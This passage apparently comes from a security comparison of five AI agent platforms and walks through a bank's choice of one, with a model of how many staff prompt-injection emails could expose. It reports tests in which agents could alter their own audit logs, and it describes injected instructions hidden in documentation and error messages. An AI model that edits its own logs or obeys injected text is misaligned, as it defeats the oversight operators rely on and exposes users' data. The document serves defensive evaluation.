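| Dependencies | 70 direct by NanoClaw's count; full list locked (documented) | Locked, but plugins can change shared packages (documented) | 12 direct; three-day delay on new releases (documented) | OpenClaw's and NVIDIA's own (documented); total unknown | Unknown |
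| Audit logs | No content, kept 30 days (documented); agent could alter logs (tested) | Session records and optional export (documented) | Unknown in the free version; offered in the paid one (documented) | Blocked connections (documented); agent could alter its own logs (tested) | Agent could alter logs in 0.24.0 (tested) |
| Release signing | Signed, and never replaced (documented) | Signed for some packaged versions; the updater follows the main code branch (documented) | Unknown | Fingerprint check (documented); signing unknown | Unknown |
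| Who stands behind it | Non-profit foundation (documented) | Nous Research, venture-backed (documented) | NanoCo, venture-backed (documented) | NVIDIA (documented) | NEAR AI (documented) |

OpenClaw's "None" in the network limits row means that sandboxed commands have no network connection. This is the strictest setting in the row, although it could be misread as an absence of limits.

Hermes and NanoClaw have no tested entries, so their columns may make them look better or worse than they are. The only outside check of Hermes that OpenClaw's developers cite is an automated scan of version 0.8.0 that a user posted online. It listed four critical and nine high-severity problems, but the user assigned those ratings.

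Dependencies and release signing have the most unknown entries, even though attackers used poisoned packages several times in 2026. OpenClaw documents signing most clearly. Its publishing system checks the signature on every release, and a corrected release always gets a new version number. Hermes's updater normally installs the newest code on the main branch, which makes it harder for a company to approve one version and stay on it.

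Hermes has a useful defence that the table doesn't show. Each time it starts, it compares its installed Python packages with a list of known malicious releases, such as the poisoned Mistral package from May. This check can warn only about attacks that researchers have already found, and by then the malware may have run.

The bottom row matters mainly because someone has to fix flaws. OpenClaw's developers argue that Nous Research answers to investors, who expect it to sell subscriptions, while their own foundation depends only on donations. But the foundation sells nothing, so a company can't buy a contract from it that guarantees support. NanoCo, which has investors, can sell one. Responsiveness is probably a better test than funding. In at least one CVE record for Hermes, the organisation that published the record says Hermes's developers did not respond to it.

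### A bank chooses an agent

Suppose a bank has two projects. In one, a software engineer wants an agent to investigate failed tests. In the other, the bank wants to put one agent in Slack for 500 staff, including people with the same jobs as Dana and Luis. The table lists the main obstacle to using each stack.

| | One engineer | 500 staff sharing an agent |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Default isolation, unless the bank turns the sandbox on | Separation between users |
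| Hermes Agent | Default isolation, unless the bank wraps the whole agent | Separation between users |
| NanoClaw | None, if the bank turns on network lockdown | Audit logs, unless the paid version provides them |
| NemoClaw | None for a trial, though it is still an early preview | Separation between users |
| IronClaw | Unknown dependencies and release signing | No independent test of its new separation |

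The engineer's agent will read error messages and public documentation, which could contain injected instructions. That rules out OpenClaw and Hermes with their default settings, because either could access everything on the engineer's computer. Separation between users doesn't matter in this case because there is only one user.

The bank should give the agent its own Linux VM with no customer data, and a token that only lets it propose changes to one code repository. The agent's programs run in containers that share the VM's kernel, so the bank's monitoring software in the VM can still see what the programs do.

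NanoClaw needs the fewest changes here because it already uses a container and keeps keys outside it. The bank mainly has to turn on network lockdown, then check that the limits hold and that the engineer's tools still work.

Hermes is a reasonable alternative if the engineer needs its memory or chat features. Nous Research's *Managed Scope* describes how an administrator can fix settings that ordinary users can't change. The bank could use this to require a container. But the feature is designed for Linux, and if the settings file is badly formatted, Hermes logs a warning and ignores the file. The agent can also change some of the managed settings for its own commands. The bank should therefore enforce the wrapper itself and use the managed settings to prevent mistakes.

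The engineer should also avoid Nous Research's model service unless its privacy mode is on. With that mode off, the service may collect prompts and use them to produce datasets and models, according to OpenClaw's developers. Hermes also works with other providers.

Requirements are different for a company with 500 staff. A bank, for example, usually has to stop employees who advise on a takeover from sharing information with those who trade shares. OpenClaw, Hermes and NemoClaw can keep the two groups' information apart only with separate copies or sandboxes, so none of them can meet this requirement as a single shared agent, however the bank configures it.

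A simple calculation shows how much separation is worth. Suppose an attacker sends one malicious email to each of *N* employees, and each email has an independent chance *p* of taking over the agent that reads it. Suppose also that a hijacked agent exposes the data of everyone who uses it. If *m* employees share each agent, the chance that at least one email succeeds against that agent is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*. The expected number of employees whose data the attacker can reach is:

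*N* × (1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*)

With 500 employees and a 0.1% chance for each email, the results are:

| Arrangement | Number of agents | Expected number of employees exposed |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for everyone | 1 | 197 |
| One agent for each team of ten | 50 | 5 |
| One agent for each employee | 500 | 0.5 |

In all three cases, the attacker has a 39% chance of at least one success, but with a single shared agent, one success exposes everyone. Real attempts would be less independent, since an email that fools one agent is more likely to fool another copy of it.

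Running 500 agents is practical because, by NanoClaw's figures, three machines with 64 GB of memory each could hold all 500 containers at once, and most staff would not use their agents at the same moment. Controlling them is harder because OpenClaw's experimental `fleet` command manages only one host. For riskier work, OpenClaw recommends running the separate gateways under gVisor or in VMs, and using separate machines for tenants who are hostile to each other.

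NanoClaw can give each employee an agent group within one installation, but it is unclear what audit records the free version keeps, so the bank might need NanoCo's paid product.

IronClaw is worth testing because it is the only one of the five whose developers advertise private workspaces within a shared installation for teams. By default, it hides these workspaces from administrators, which protects Dana's letter but could make it harder for the bank to investigate misconduct.

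United Nations University's *From Laptop to Organization* describes a system of separate workspaces in which staff sign in with their work accounts and have an agent within 60 seconds, with nothing to install. A bank would need to build such a system, as the university did, or buy one.

One agent per team is a possible compromise, because OpenClaw's developers support teams whose members trust each other. The bank would manage 50 gateways instead of 500, but it would have to group people by which data they may see rather than by the organisation chart. Dana might need her own agent even within human resources, since most of her colleagues have no reason to read a dismissal letter.
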